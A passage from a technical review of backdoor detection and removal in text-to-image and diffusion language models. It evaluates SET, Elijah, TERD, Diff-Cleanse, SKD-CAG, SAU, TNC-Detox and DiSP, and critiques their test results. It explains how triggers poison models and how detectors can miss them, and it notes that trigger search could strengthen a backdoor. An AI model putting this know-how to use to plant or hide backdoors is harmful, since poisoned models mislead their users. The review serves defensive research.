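A detector could do well on this test by recognising cats. The topic could also lower a detector's score, if prompts about cats produce very typical reactions and so land near the centre of the sphere. The AUROC of 83.4% therefore reflects both the trigger and the topic. Running the same prompts through a clean model, which has no backdoor to detect, would show how much is due to the topic. Comparing each triggered prompt with the same prompt minus the trigger, as DAA's tests did, would also help separate the two effects.

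IBA raises a similar problem, because all its triggered prompts share a rare grammatical pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained the attack with near-miss sentences, made by adding, deleting or reordering words in triggered prompts, so that the model would treat them as benign. These near-misses would also be the fairest benign prompts for testing a detector, because a detector that only had to separate the pattern from ordinary captions could succeed by flagging odd grammar.

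Image generator users often list subjects, styles and artists in their prompts, while MS-COCO captions are plain descriptions of photographs. A sphere fitted to these captions might exclude many ordinary prompts, so an operator would do better to fit it to prompts from the service's own users. UFID had a similar problem when its threshold came from general prompts and the test prompts described portraits.

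### Small changes, large falls

SET's developers also varied the design one choice at a time. The first row gives the standard version's scores, averaged over the five attacks.

| Version | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard SET** | **95.1** | **84.8** |
| Down blocks only | 57.9 | 68.8 |
| Up blocks only | 56.0 | 59.4 |
| Middle block only | 53.9 | 50.0 |
| All layers | 64.7 | 63.3 |
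| No scaling of self-attention | 33.8 | 51.8 |
| Only factors below 1 (0.15 to 0.35) | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| Only factors above 1 (5 to 20) | 77.6 | 75.3 |
| 600 benign prompts | 37.8 | 54.9 |
| 800 benign prompts | 61.8 | 63.7 |
| 1,200 benign prompts | 44.5 | 62.1 |
| 1,500 benign prompts | 70.1 | 74.7 |
| Measuring the attention weights without the values | 37.5 | 57.6 |
| Scaling after the softmax | 45.7 | 53.3 |
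| Scaling after the softmax, without the values | 42.6 | 58.4 |
| Step 1 only | 14.3 | 49.5 |
| Step 3 only | 42.0 | 57.2 |
| Step 7 only | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| Step 9 only | 30.8 | 49.5 |

Some of these drops make sense. Multiplying the weights after the softmax makes the whole output larger without changing the words' relative weights, so the measurement reveals little about how the model divides attention among them. Leaving out the values hides any backdoor that changes what a word contributes without changing how much attention it gets.

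The size of the drops in AUROC is harder to explain. Each of the 18 changes lowers it by at least 17.5 points. Ten push it below 50%, and the average is 48.5%, slightly worse than chance. The down blocks and up blocks are nearly useless separately but excellent together, yet adding the remaining layers lowers AUROC by 30 points. Without self-attention scaling, the detector is much closer to the one the theorem describes, but its AUROC is 33.8%.

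The number of benign prompts has the strangest effect. Increasing it from 1,000 to 1,200 should hardly change the estimate of what a normal prompt looks like, but AUROC falls from 95.1% to 44.5%, then recovers to 70.1% at 1,500. SET's developers suggest that too few prompts describe the normal range badly, while too many add variety and enlarge the benign region. A larger region could lower accuracy, but AUROC depends only on the order of the distances, not on the radius, so the region's size could affect it only indirectly, through the training of the encoder. The explanation also doesn't account for the recovery at 1,500.

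At step 1 the AUROC is 14.3%, so reversing the detector's verdicts would raise it to 85.7%. The measurements distinguish triggered prompts from benign ones at this step, but the triggered prompts land nearer the centre. One-class learning cannot rule this out. If benign prompts react in many different ways and a trigger always forces the same near-average reaction, the triggered prompts will fall near the centre of the sphere, and a detector that looks only for outliers will miss them all.

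Unstable training may be part of the cause. An encoder can satisfy the soft-boundary objective perfectly by mapping every prompt to the centre, which shrinks the sphere to nothing and makes the detector useless. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes how to prevent this collapse as a recurring question in one-class learning, and *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) warns that the standard method is not fully protected against it. SET's encoder clearly didn't collapse in the version that scored 95.1%, but a partial collapse, in which the encoder discards just the differences that matter, could produce erratic scores like the ones in the table. Training each version several times from different random starting points would show how much of the variation is due to chance, but the table gives only one figure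 for each version.

The table also weakens the claim that SET needs no knowledge of the attack. Running the detector takes only benign prompts, but choosing to use 1,000 of them rather than 1,200, or the first five steps rather than step 7, requires scores computed on triggered prompts. The standard version is the best of 19 on the same scores reported as the main result, so the 95.1% is probably somewhat too high. A fairer test would choose the design using some attacks and evaluate it on others. A defender with a different base model or different prompts cannot tell whether the standard settings are still suitable.

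The best steps for one detector are evidently no guide to the best steps for another. NDDL, a September 2026 method from Li and colleagues that includes their trigger localiser, also trains only on benign prompts. It learns to predict how a summary of the attention, the latent and the predicted noise changes from one step to the next, and flags prompts for which the prediction is badly wrong. It worked best on steps 16 to 30 and worst on steps 1 to 15, where SET takes all its measurements. The two findings are compatible, because SET measures how strongly the words steer the picture, which they do most at the start, while NDDL measures how far the picture has deviated from a normal course, and small deviations take time to add up.

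As of October 2026, SET appears to have no later version, public code or independent replication. Two comparisons of detectors from September 2026 leave it out. Li and colleagues compared NDDL with T2IShield, UFID, NaviT2I and STEDF. In *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) compared their scanner, which searches LoRA add-on files for hidden triggers, with NaviT2I and a detector called GrainPS. An outside test of SET could well give different figures, because scores in this field vary widely between laboratories. For example, Li and colleagues measured T2IShield's AUROC on EvilEdit at 85.8%, while SET's developers measured it at 45.0% at most.

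## Detecting a poisoned model by reconstructing its trigger

SET and the other detectors described so far check prompts, but someone who has just downloaded a model would want to know whether it is poisoned before using it. Trigger inversion tests for this by searching for an input that makes the model behave as a backdoored model would. If the search succeeds, the defender has evidence that the model is poisoned and a trigger to remove.

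Trigger reconstruction, or inversion, comes from work on image classifiers. For each label, the defender looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign that label to other images, and one unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. A diffusion model has no labels to go through. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) proposed the first inversion method for diffusion models, followed by *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) and *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). All three look for triggers in the starting noise, mostly in models that take no prompt.

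### Searching for a pattern in the noise

A poisoned model normally starts from noise ε that averages zero at every pixel. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a fixed pattern r, such as a grey box, so that the noise averages r instead. The model then generates the target, for example a picture of a hat. Three attacks work this way: BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and a version of VillanDiffusion that puts the trigger in the noise instead of the prompt.

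Elijah relies on how these attacks train the network. Denoising has to remove the trigger gradually, so the network's prediction at each step should contain some fixed share λ of it. Elijah therefore looks for a pattern τ that minimises

Loss(τ) = ‖ E_ε[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ ‖

M is the network's noise prediction, T is the first denoising step, and E_ε is the average over many random noises. Without a trigger, the predictions average about zero, so any remaining average must come from τ. An and colleagues use only step T because the defender knows the exact noise distribution there. They set λ to 0.5 after trying values from 0 to 1 on some of their models.

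If the trigger raises one pixel by 0.8 and the backdoored network's prediction at that pixel then averages 0.4, the loss is |0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8| = 0. A clean network receives almost pure noise at step T and probably returns most of its input, so its prediction might average 0.8, for a loss of 0.4. But an all-zero trigger (τ = 0) gives a loss of about zero in any model. Elijah has no term to rule this out, so it depends on starting the search from random values between 0 and 1.

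The choice of λ is also a weakness. Mo and colleagues calculate that the correct share is zero for TrojDiff and unknown to the defender for VillanDiffusion. TERD avoids the problem by comparing two noises, ε₁ and ε₂, that carry the same candidate trigger r:

Loss(r) = ‖ [F(x₁, t) − ε₁] − [F(x₂, t) − ε₂] ‖ − w‖r‖

F is the network, and x₁ and x₂ are its two noisy inputs. If each prediction contains the true noise plus the same unknown multiple of r, the subtraction cancels that multiple. The last term, with a small weight w, rewards larger patterns, which keeps the search away from zero.

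To build x₁ and x₂, TERD also needs the target image, which the defender doesn't have. The target image has little effect at the noisiest steps, so TERD first uses random noise in its place. It then generates an image from the estimated trigger in ten steps and uses that image to refine the estimate. On an A100 graphics card, the whole search took 11 to 24 minutes, less than 1% of the time needed to train the model.

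Diff-Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the finished images resemble one another, as measured by an image encoder, without assuming anything about how the trigger passes through the network. Jiang and colleagues found that clean models also have such patterns, which they call natural triggers, but that these usually produce blank or noisy images. To exclude them, the method penalises images whose entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, is extremely low or high. Without this penalty, detection accuracy fell from 97–100% to 51–75%.

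Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, extended Elijah's idea to the first 50 denoising steps. Their method, PureDiffusion, needs a value of λ for each step, which they derive from the attack's own equations. For BadDiffusion it is

λ_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (1 − √α_t)/(1 − α_t)

where α_t is the share of the signal's variance that survives step t of the noising process, and ᾱ_t is the product of these shares up to t. The fraction simplifies to 1/(1 + √α_t), which is close to one half when α_t is close to 1. The square root in front is close to 1 at the noisiest steps, which explains why Elijah's 0.5 works for this attack.

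A defender who uses these equations has to know or guess which attack to look for. If the model's noise settings are unavailable, PureDiffusion plants its own trigger in a copy of the model and measures λ there, so the defender again has to choose an attack. The recovered triggers sometimes work better than the originals, so an attacker could use the same search to strengthen a backdoor.

### From a trigger to a verdict

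The search always returns some pattern, even from a clean model, so the defender needs another test. Elijah adds the pattern to 16 random noise samples, generates an image from each, and measures how much the images differ from one another and how noisy they look. Low values suggest a backdoor. The defender can set the cut-offs using clean models alone, or get them from a classifier trained on both clean models and models poisoned by a different attack.

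This test assumes a single target image, but TrojDiff can also make the trigger produce varied pictures from a class, such as horses. TERD therefore tests the pattern itself, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the triggered noise distribution is from the normal one. If only the mean has moved, the divergence at a pixel is r²/2. TERD computes the mean and variance of this divergence over the image.

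The mean and the variance are both needed because triggers differ in size. A trigger that adds 0.5 to every pixel gives a mean of 0.125 and no variance. A patch that adds 2 to 1% of the pixels gives a mean of only 0.02 but a variance of about 0.04. A clean model should score low on both.

All the methods were highly accurate in their developers' own tests. An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models and classified 98% to 100% correctly. Mo and colleagues report no errors on 100 clean and 120 backdoored models. Diff-Cleanse scored 97% to 100% on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. But Elijah's results changed greatly when other teams ran it, even though all the tests below gave it a trained classifier.

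| Attack | Elijah's own accuracy | Accuracy in Diff-Cleanse's tests | In TERD's tests: clean models passed / backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 100% | 100% / 52% |
| TrojDiff | 98% | 100% (single target image) | 0% / 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 100% | 50–100% | 3% / 62% |

In TERD's tests on TrojDiff, Elijah flagged every model, including all the clean ones. Mo and colleagues attribute Elijah's failures to recovered triggers that often produce poor images. Its classifier may also have been trained on too few clean models in this comparison. An and colleagues trained it on about 120, but Mo and colleagues used five for TERD's classifier and may have used equally few for Elijah's.

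TERD's perfect score has also been disputed. Truong and Le report that both Elijah and TERD work well on simple triggers, such as a white square, but often fail when the pattern is complex or the attacker poisoned little of the training data. They claim near-perfect detection for PureDiffusion, which combines a test of the images with TERD's KL test of the pattern. Combining them makes sense because a varied target can defeat the image test and a trigger that resembles ordinary noise can defeat the KL test. But given what happened to Elijah, the claim needs independent testing.

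### Removing the backdoor with the recovered trigger

Elijah's repair fine-tunes the network M_θ and keeps a frozen copy M_f as a reference. It minimises

‖M_θ(ε + τ) − M_f(ε)‖ + ‖M_θ(ε) − M_f(ε)‖ + L

averaged over random noise. The first term makes the network treat triggered noise like ordinary noise. The second preserves its response to ordinary noise, and L is the usual training loss on clean images.

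The last term was essential. With only the first two, the attacker's trigger stopped working within 20 updates, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. Testing only the original trigger would have missed the remaining backdoor. With all three terms, ASR fell by between 96% and 100%, and FID rose by about 3% on average. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left the ASR close to 100%.

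L requires clean images, but the defender can generate them with the backdoored model, which still produces good pictures from ordinary noise. These images worked as well as a tenth of the original training data.

Diff-Cleanse removes parts of the network instead. It estimates how much each channel, a group of weights that produces one feature, matters to the model's performance on clean and on triggered inputs. It then deletes the 1% to 2% of channels whose importance differs most between the two and fine-tunes the rest to match the unpruned model on clean inputs. This almost eliminated the backdoors, while FID rose by 2.8 to 4.1 points. An existing method that deletes the channels least important to clean images had to remove 7% to 13% of all channels for the same effect, and FID rose by 4.4 to 8.5 points.

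Neither repair needs an exact copy of the trigger. An and colleagues observed that the recovered pattern usually differs from the real trigger, and Jiang and colleagues could remove backdoors even with patterns that seldom activated them.

### Why text triggers are harder to reconstruct

None of these methods can be applied directly to a backdoor like Rickrolling or EvilEdit. Mo and colleagues exclude text triggers because they think defenders can easily handle them by cleaning the text encoder or inspecting prompts, and Jiang and colleagues give a similar reason. That view is too optimistic, since cleaning the text encoder doesn't remove the many text backdoors in the U-Net, and a person inspecting prompts has no reason to suspect a word like "latte". PureDiffusion also excludes text encoders, and Lin and colleagues test Elijah and TERD only on models without prompts.

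A search can adjust the numbers in a noise pattern a little at a time, but it can't adjust words this way because text is discrete. A defender could instead search over the vectors that represent words inside the encoder, but the best vector may not belong to any real word. Finding a vector that produces a certain picture also doesn't show that anybody planted that association, because Textual Inversion can find a vector for a new subject in a clean model.

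Trying real words as triggers quickly becomes impractical as the number of words grows. At 14 seconds per picture, as in T2IShield's timings, generating one picture for each of the 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary would take eight days, which a determined defender could manage. Generating one for every ordered pair of tokens would take more than a thousand years. Some triggers are grammatical patterns rather than particular words. One of the IBA triggers that Wang and colleagues used to test DAA is the sequence preposition, article, noun, verb, noun. A list of words and phrases would not include this pattern, though a list of whole sentences might contain an example by accident.

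The starting noise can't reveal a text trigger either, because the trigger leaves it unchanged. Elijah and TERD both rely on normal noise averaging zero, which makes any consistent shift suspicious. Prompts have no such neutral point, because every meaningful word, such as "lighthouse", should consistently shift the network's predictions.

The defender also doesn't know what the target looks like. Noise-based methods often don't need to know, because a single repeated image reveals the backdoor. Repetition is a less reliable sign in text-to-image models. A clean model may produce nearly the same picture every time it is given a famous painting's title, while an EvilEdit trigger produces varied pictures of the wrong animal. A zebra is easy to recognise as wrong if the prompt asked for a cat, but much harder if the prompt is a nonsense word from an automated search, because no picture is obviously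 right.

### What exists for text-to-image models

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published method that reconstructs a text trigger from the full weights of a text-to-image model. TokenScanner is probably the closest, but it searches LoRA files, and complete models can also contain backdoors.

Another 2026 method, STEDF, may be able to classify whole models without recovering a trigger. Li and colleagues say it distinguishes malicious models from benign ones by patterns in the weights and changes over the denoising steps. However, their comparison tests it on prompts, so it doesn't show how often STEDF would misclassify a model. Like T2IShield, their own method, NDDL, can locate a trigger only in a prompt that someone has already supplied.

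Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, a different team from the one behind T2IShield, argue that triggers are too varied to recover reliably and abandon inversion altogether. Their system, TNC-Defense, measures how much the predicted noise changes from one denoising step to the next:

TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_{t−1})

where ε̂_t is the prediction at step t. Triggered prompts cause spikes at certain steps, which the system detects by comparison with about 500 clean samples. An outside auditor can do this from logs of the predicted noise, so the company running the model doesn't have to share its weights.

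The company then makes several reworded versions of a flagged prompt that still contain the trigger, and fine-tunes the model on the steps where the spikes occurred. It doesn't need to identify the trigger word. Averaged over five attacks, this disabled 98.5% of triggered samples, with a mild loss of image quality. But the process can't start until a triggered prompt appears in the logs, so nobody can use it to check whether a newly downloaded model is safe.

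## SKD-CAG: removing a backdoor whose trigger is known

A defender who can't reconstruct a text trigger from the weights may still learn it another way, such as from a prompt that a detector has flagged. Self-Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Attention Guidance (SKD-CAG) is a method from August 2025 for removing a backdoor once its trigger is known. It retrains the poisoned model to respond to a triggered prompt as it already responds to the same prompt without the trigger.

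*Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) assumes a defender who can change all the weights and knows the trigger phrase, but has neither the original training data nor a clean copy of the model. This defender could also filter the trigger out of prompts, but that would leave the backdoor in the weights.

### The poisoned model as its own teacher

Knowledge distillation normally trains a small network, the student, to copy the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. SKD-CAG uses the backdoored model in both roles. The teacher receives a benign prompt, and the student receives the same prompt with the trigger added. The backdoored model still generates good images from benign prompts, so the teacher's output can serve as the student's training target.

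The training changes only the U-Net, which is the part that BadT2I poisons. It uses two losses. The first compares the noise that the teacher and the student predict:

L_pred = (1/(W·H·C)) Σ (P_teacher − P_student)²

The sum covers every value in the two predictions, which have width W, height H and C channels. The second loss compares the cross-attention maps M for each of the prompt's N tokens:

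L_attn = (1/(N·W·H)) Σₙ Σ (Mⁿ_teacher − Mⁿ_student)²

Here W and H are the width and height of the maps. A setting α between 0 and 1 determines the balance between the two losses:

L = (1 − α)·L_pred + α·L_attn

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues use α = 0.5.

Suppose the benign prompt is "a majestic castle on a hill" and the trigger is "New Trigger", the phrase used in one of the SKD-CAG tests. One training step could then go as follows, with invented numbers for a grid of only four positions.

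1. The teacher receives the benign prompt, and the student receives "New Trigger a majestic castle on a hill". Both start from the same noisy latent at the same denoising step, so that only the prompt differs.
2. The attacker's patch belongs in the upper left. There the teacher predicts noise of 0.3 and the student predicts 1.1. They agree at the other three positions, so L_pred = 0.8²/4 = 0.16.
3. To keep the sum short, count "castle", "hill" and the trigger as the only tokens. In the upper left, the teacher gives "castle" and "hill" a weight of 0.5 each. The student gives them 0.1 each and the trigger 0.8. If the trigger's weight should be zero and the maps agree everywhere else, L_attn = (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.64)/12 = 0.08.
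4. The total is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.12. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce it, then moves on to another prompt.

The teacher should be a frozen copy. If its weights changed along with the student's, the two could converge on the same wrong output.

Neither loss constrains the student's output on benign prompts, which the same U-Net also has to draw. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies self-distillation to models that write text by filling in masked words, and adds a loss term for benign prompts. The student also receives the prompt without the trigger, and the added term penalises any departure from the frozen teacher's output, with the same weight as the removal term. Elijah's repair for noise triggers includes a similar safeguard. SKD-CAG could add such a term with little extra computation, since the teacher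 already processes the benign prompt.

### Choosing a target for the trigger's attention

The teacher's prompt doesn't contain the trigger, so the teacher has no attention map for it. The defender therefore has to supply a target for the student's map, and Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three targets.

- With Gaussian noise, the target is a map of random values. This should scatter the trigger's attention so that it no longer focuses on the place where the patch appears.
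- With a black image, the target is zero everywhere, which teaches the U-Net to ignore the trigger.
- With random words, the defender puts unrelated words in the teacher's prompt where the trigger would be, and the trigger's maps have to match theirs.

The black image best fits how attention works, because the weights at each position add up to 1. In the example, "castle" and "hill" take up all the weight in the teacher's maps, so the student can match those maps exactly only if the trigger's weight is zero. A noise target gives the trigger nonzero weight and may also contain negative values, which attention weights can't have, so the student can't match all its targets exactly. Random words give consistent maps, but they leave the trigger with as much attention as an ordinary word, so it can still affect the image.

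### Results on two BadT2I backdoors

The experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 10,000 captioned images from MS-COCO. One BadT2I backdoor adds a patch to the upper left of the picture, and the other turns the whole picture black and white. After each repair, people judged whether the pictures from 100 triggered prompts showed the patch or the black-and-white style. Removal accuracy is the share of pictures without the backdoor's effect, which is 100% minus the ASR.

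The table includes two baselines. Fine-tuning reversal trains the model on the original, unpoisoned images with triggered captions, so that the trigger no longer has an effect. Concept erasure is an existing method for making a model stop producing an artist's style or a kind of content. It compares the model's predictions with and without the concept, then trains the model to move its predictions away from the concept. *eval-unlearn* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, lists it as ESD, among those that gradually retrain the model.

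Image quality is the CLIP-IQA score, which uses CLIP to rate how good a picture looks. Higher is better.

| Method | Patch: removal | Patch: quality | Style: removal | Style: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 0.6496 | – | 0.7016 |
| Fine-tuning reversal | 97% | 0.6735 | 81% | 0.6374 |
| Concept erasure | 20% | 0.5843 | 59% | 0.7139 |
| Self-distillation, no attention loss | 97% | 0.6932 | 90% | 0.7046 |
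| SKD-CAG, noise | 100% | 0.6891 | 85% | 0.7135 |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 98% | 0.7071 | 93% | 0.7162 |
| SKD-CAG, random words | 45% | 0.6677 | 76% | 0.7117 |

Most of the removal comes from self-distillation alone. It matches fine-tuning reversal on the patch and beats it on the style. It also doesn't need the original images, and it trains for 75 epochs instead of 200. This is the strongest result in the table because it shows that a poisoned model's own behaviour can replace clean training data.

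The attention loss adds little to removal and can reduce it. With the noise target, removal of the style falls from 90% to 85%. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues explain that noise only disrupts where the trigger's attention goes, while the black image reduces the attention itself. A style affects the whole picture, so there is no particular location to disrupt by scattering the attention. Random words lower removal of the patch much more, from 97% to 45%.

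The attention loss may be more useful for preserving the composition. In the published samples, self-distillation alone removes the patch but produces a noticeably different picture, whereas SKD-CAG with noise stays close to what the model drew before it was poisoned. Hertz and colleagues likewise found that copying attention maps carries over an image's layout. However, the evidence is only a handful of pictures, and the quality score, CLIP-IQA, can't show whether the composition was preserved because it doesn't compare a picture with its prompt or with an earlier picture.

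The abstract's figures of 100% for the patch and 93% for the style come from different targets. A defender who knows the trigger can run it, see what it does and choose a target accordingly. But the black image is probably the better default, because it removes 98% of the patch backdoor and 93% of the style backdoor, with the best quality score on both.

### Why the attention loss fails alone

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also varied α on the patch backdoor, using 50 prompts. Removal was 97% at α = 0.3, 100% at 0.5, 90% at 0.7 and 0% at 1, where only the attention loss remains. The 97% can't be right for 50 prompts, because it would mean 48.5 pictures, but a rounding error can't explain the complete failure at α = 1.

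One likely reason is that the maps leave out the value vectors, so the attention loss doesn't compare these vectors or the layers that process the result. The trigger can also affect the image through other words. In the published examples it comes first in the prompt, and CLIP's encoder computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so the vectors for "castle" and "hill" may contain information about the trigger. The U-Net could respond to that information even if it gave the trigger's own token no attention. The prediction loss addresses both problems because it compares the U-Net's final output.

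Another test multiplied L_attn by t divided by the total number of steps, which gave the attention loss more weight at the noisy early steps, where the layout forms. The pictures looked slightly better, but the backdoor's effect didn't disappear completely. The test can't isolate the effect of timing, because the factor averages about one half and so also weakened the attention loss overall, much as lowering α from 0.5 to about 0.33 would.

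### How certain the percentages are

With 100 test prompts, the 95% confidence interval for a result of 93% runs from about 86% to 97%, and for 100% it runs from about 96% to 100%. A 100% result therefore doesn't prove that the trigger never works. A trigger that still worked once in 50 attempts would produce a 100% result about 13% of the time.

Several differences in the table are also too small to show which variant is best. If self-distillation worked equally well on the patch with and without the noise target, all three failures would still come from the same variant about a quarter of the time. The drop from 90% to 85% on the style could also easily be chance. The failures of random words and concept erasure on the patch are far too large to be explained by chance.

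These intervals cover only variation between prompts. Variation between triggers or between poisoned models can be much larger. In T2IShield's tests, for example, UCE removed some triggers almost completely and barely affected others, so testing a hundred prompts with a single trigger would have made it look either perfect or useless.

The table also gives no success rate for the triggers before the repair. If a trigger sometimes failed even then, part of the removal accuracy isn't due to the method. Black and white is one of the easiest styles to recognise, so human judgement was probably reliable here, but the 93% is weak evidence about subtler styles.

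### Knowing only part of the trigger

A defender may know only one word of a longer trigger. NaviT2I, for instance, identifies the word whose removal changes the model's activity most. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tested this case on the patch backdoor with the trigger "New Trigger", using the noise target.

| Phrase used in the repair | Removal | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| "New Trigger" | 100% | 0.6891 |
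| "New" | 99% | 0.7045 |
| "Trigger" | 95% | 0.6961 |

The paper concludes that SKD-CAG remains very effective in practical scenarios. This is encouraging, but the result can arise in two quite different ways.

Either word alone may have partly activated the backdoor, since Chew and colleagues found that backdoors can spread to neighbouring phrases. The repair would then have acted on the real backdoor. If "New" alone did nothing, the student and the teacher would have drawn almost the same picture from the start, leaving the prediction loss little to correct. Most of the training signal would have come from the attention loss, which taught the U-Net to scatter its attention to "New". That would disable a trigger that needs both words, but it might also stop the model from responding to "new" in a benign prompt such as "a new bicycle".

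Counting how often each word produced the patch before the repair would separate the two explanations. Prompts that use "new" in its ordinary sense would show how much the repair harms that use, which the quality score can't measure. The test also doesn't extend easily to longer triggers, since one word is half of "New Trigger" but much less of a whole sentence.

### Spatial Attention Unlearning

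The same five researchers published *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan et al., 2025) in April 2025, four months before SKD-CAG. That method also assumes a known trigger, but it corrects the latents.

Spatial Attention Unlearning (SAU) averages the latents from many triggered prompts and from many benign ones. The difference between the averages, h_t = μ_p − μ_c, shows what the trigger adds and where. For a new picture, SAU measures how closely each position resembles this pattern. It then builds a primary mask over the positions most like it and, after blurring, a wider secondary mask around them. A sigmoid function softens the masks' edges. Finally, SAU mixes the poisoned latent h_p with the clean latent h_c:

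h_final = h_p(1 − m_p)(1 − m_s) + α·h_c·m_p + ½α·h_c·m_s

where m_p and m_s are the softened masks and α is the strength of the correction, unrelated to SKD-CAG's α. A slight blur then hides the seams.

The secondary mask is meant to correct the surrounding area more gently, but the printed formula doesn't do this. Where only the secondary mask is close to 1, the factor (1 − m_s) removes nearly all of the poisoned latent, and the formula adds the clean latent with a weight of α/2. Where both masks are close to 1, that weight is 3α/2. No single α makes the weights add up to 1 in both areas, so the working code presumably adjusts them.

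SAU removed the patch from every one of more than 100 test images, with a quality score of 0.7023, which is between SKD-CAG's scores for noise and for the black image. For the black-and-white style, which a mask can't isolate because it covers the entire picture, Jha and colleagues report only partial mitigation and give no percentage.

SAU's published steps edit latents but don't update the weights, so the backdoor would stay in the model and the correction would have to run for every picture. The correction also needs a clean latent, which the model produces from the prompt without the trigger. A defender who can generate that latent could use the resulting picture and skip the mixing. SKD-CAG avoids this by storing the correction in the weights.

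### How SKD-CAG compares with other repairs

Concept erasure was a weak baseline in these tests. It removed the patch from 9% of pictures after 200 epochs, 20% after 400 and 13% after 600, so longer training didn't reliably help, and it blurred the images. The method pushes the model away from a concept without specifying what to draw instead. ReFACT and UCE, the two editing methods in T2IShield, were available and would have been more informative baselines.

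A later test gives some idea of how the two editors would have done. Wang and colleagues compared them with TNC-Detox, the repair stage of their own TNC-Defense system, on four backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Each cell gives the remaining ASR, then the FID on benign prompts.

| Method | BadT2I, one token | BadT2I, sentence | EvilEdit | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100% / 39.3 | 100% / 41.2 | 46.8% / 36.3 | 92.9% / 54.8 |
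| ReFACT | 0.5% / 39.4 | 74.5% / 41.2 | 37.3% / 36.8 | 81.7% / 54.8 |
| UCE | 0.8% / 128.5 | 0.1% / 46.7 | 0.6% / 112.4 | 91.4% / 73.3 |
| TNC-Detox | 0% / 43.5 | 0% / 46.6 | 4% / 44.4 | 2% / 35.1 |

Both BadT2I backdoors here add a patch. When the trigger was a single token, ReFACT almost eliminated the target and left benign images unchanged, so SKD-CAG would have little room to improve there. SKD-CAG may do better on longer triggers, which ReFACT handled badly, but nobody appears to have compared the two directly. SKD-CAG also repairs the U-Net itself, which ReFACT does not modify.

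TNC-Detox works from a flagged prompt instead of a known trigger. A language model expands the prompt into 100 longer versions. A second, clean model draws each version, and the poisoned model then trains on noisy versions x_ref of those pictures, minimising

‖ε̂(x_ref, t, c) − ε‖² + 0.1·cos(ε̂(x_ref, t, c), ε̂(x_poison, t, c))

The first term is the usual training loss, applied to a correct picture and a triggered prompt c. The second uses x_poison, a noisy version of the poisoned model's own picture, and pushes the two predictions in different directions. Training with the first term alone closely resembles fine-tuning reversal, and it left the average ASR at 39% after the same 50 steps. The full method reduced it to 1.5% and took about three minutes on an A100 graphics card.

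SKD-CAG requires the trigger but no second model, while TNC-Detox requires a clean model that behaves normally on the flagged prompt. The clean model can be older than the one being repaired. Wang and colleagues repaired the larger SDXL with pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4, and the ASR fell to between 0% and 5.5%. Someone who downloaded a custom model for its unusual style may not have a clean model that can reproduce that style, which would make SKD-CAG more practical.

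### Attacks and conditions that remain untested

SKD-CAG's published results cover two of BadT2I's three kinds of target, but not object replacement. Wang and colleagues argue that unlearning a trigger such as "beautiful dog" also makes a model forget the dog. This applies to UCE when it maps the whole phrase to an empty prompt, but SKD-CAG can avoid the problem if the defender correctly chooses to omit only "beautiful" from the teacher's prompt and keep "dog".

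Backdoors in the text encoder are a harder case. Rickrolling can make the encoder produce nearly the same vectors for every triggered prompt, whether the user asked for a castle or a bicycle. Retraining the U-Net can't recover the request from those vectors. It might even damage the images for benign prompts about the attacker's subject, since those prompts produce similar vectors. A defender could apply the same idea to the encoder instead, training it to encode a triggered prompt like the benign one, but SKD-CAG doesn't do this. The teacher may also be less reliable after such an attack. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) is about semantic drift in models with an attacked encoder, and if the teacher's benign outputs had drifted, the student would learn the same error.

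Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also removed one trigger at a time. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) studies models with several trigger–target pairs, which can interfere with one another. Removing one pair might weaken the others, or it might leave them intact without the defender knowing they exist.

The SKD-CAG tests also did not include training the repaired model further to see whether the backdoor returned. SKD-CAG teaches the U-Net a new response to the trigger, but the old one may remain. *It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models* presents an attack that exploits the incompleteness of common unlearning methods, and SKD-CAG's tests include no such attack. An and colleagues used Elijah to disable the original noise trigger in 20 updates, then found another pattern that still produced the target. A comparable check for SKD-CAG would try synonyms, misspellings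 and near neighbours of the trigger, first on the repaired model and again after ordinary fine-tuning.

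## DiSP: removing a backdoor by rewriting the poisoned training data

SKD-CAG works only if the defender knows the trigger. Diffusion Self-Purification (DiSP), a method from February 2026, removes a backdoor without that knowledge, but the defender needs the model's training data. The defender uses the poisoned model to generate new answers to its training examples with part of each input hidden, then trains the model on those answers. Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced DiSP in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* for models that take an image as input and generate text by filling in masked tokens. They did not test it on text-to-image models.

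### Models that read a picture and write text

A multimodal diffusion language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer, which is roughly the reverse of what Stable Diffusion does. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small network called the projector converts these into visual tokens that the language model can process alongside the words of the question.

The "noise" in this kind of diffusion is masking. During training, the model receives the picture v, the question p and an answer in which some tokens have been replaced by a mask. The share of masked tokens depends on a time t between 0 and 1, and the model learns to lower the average of

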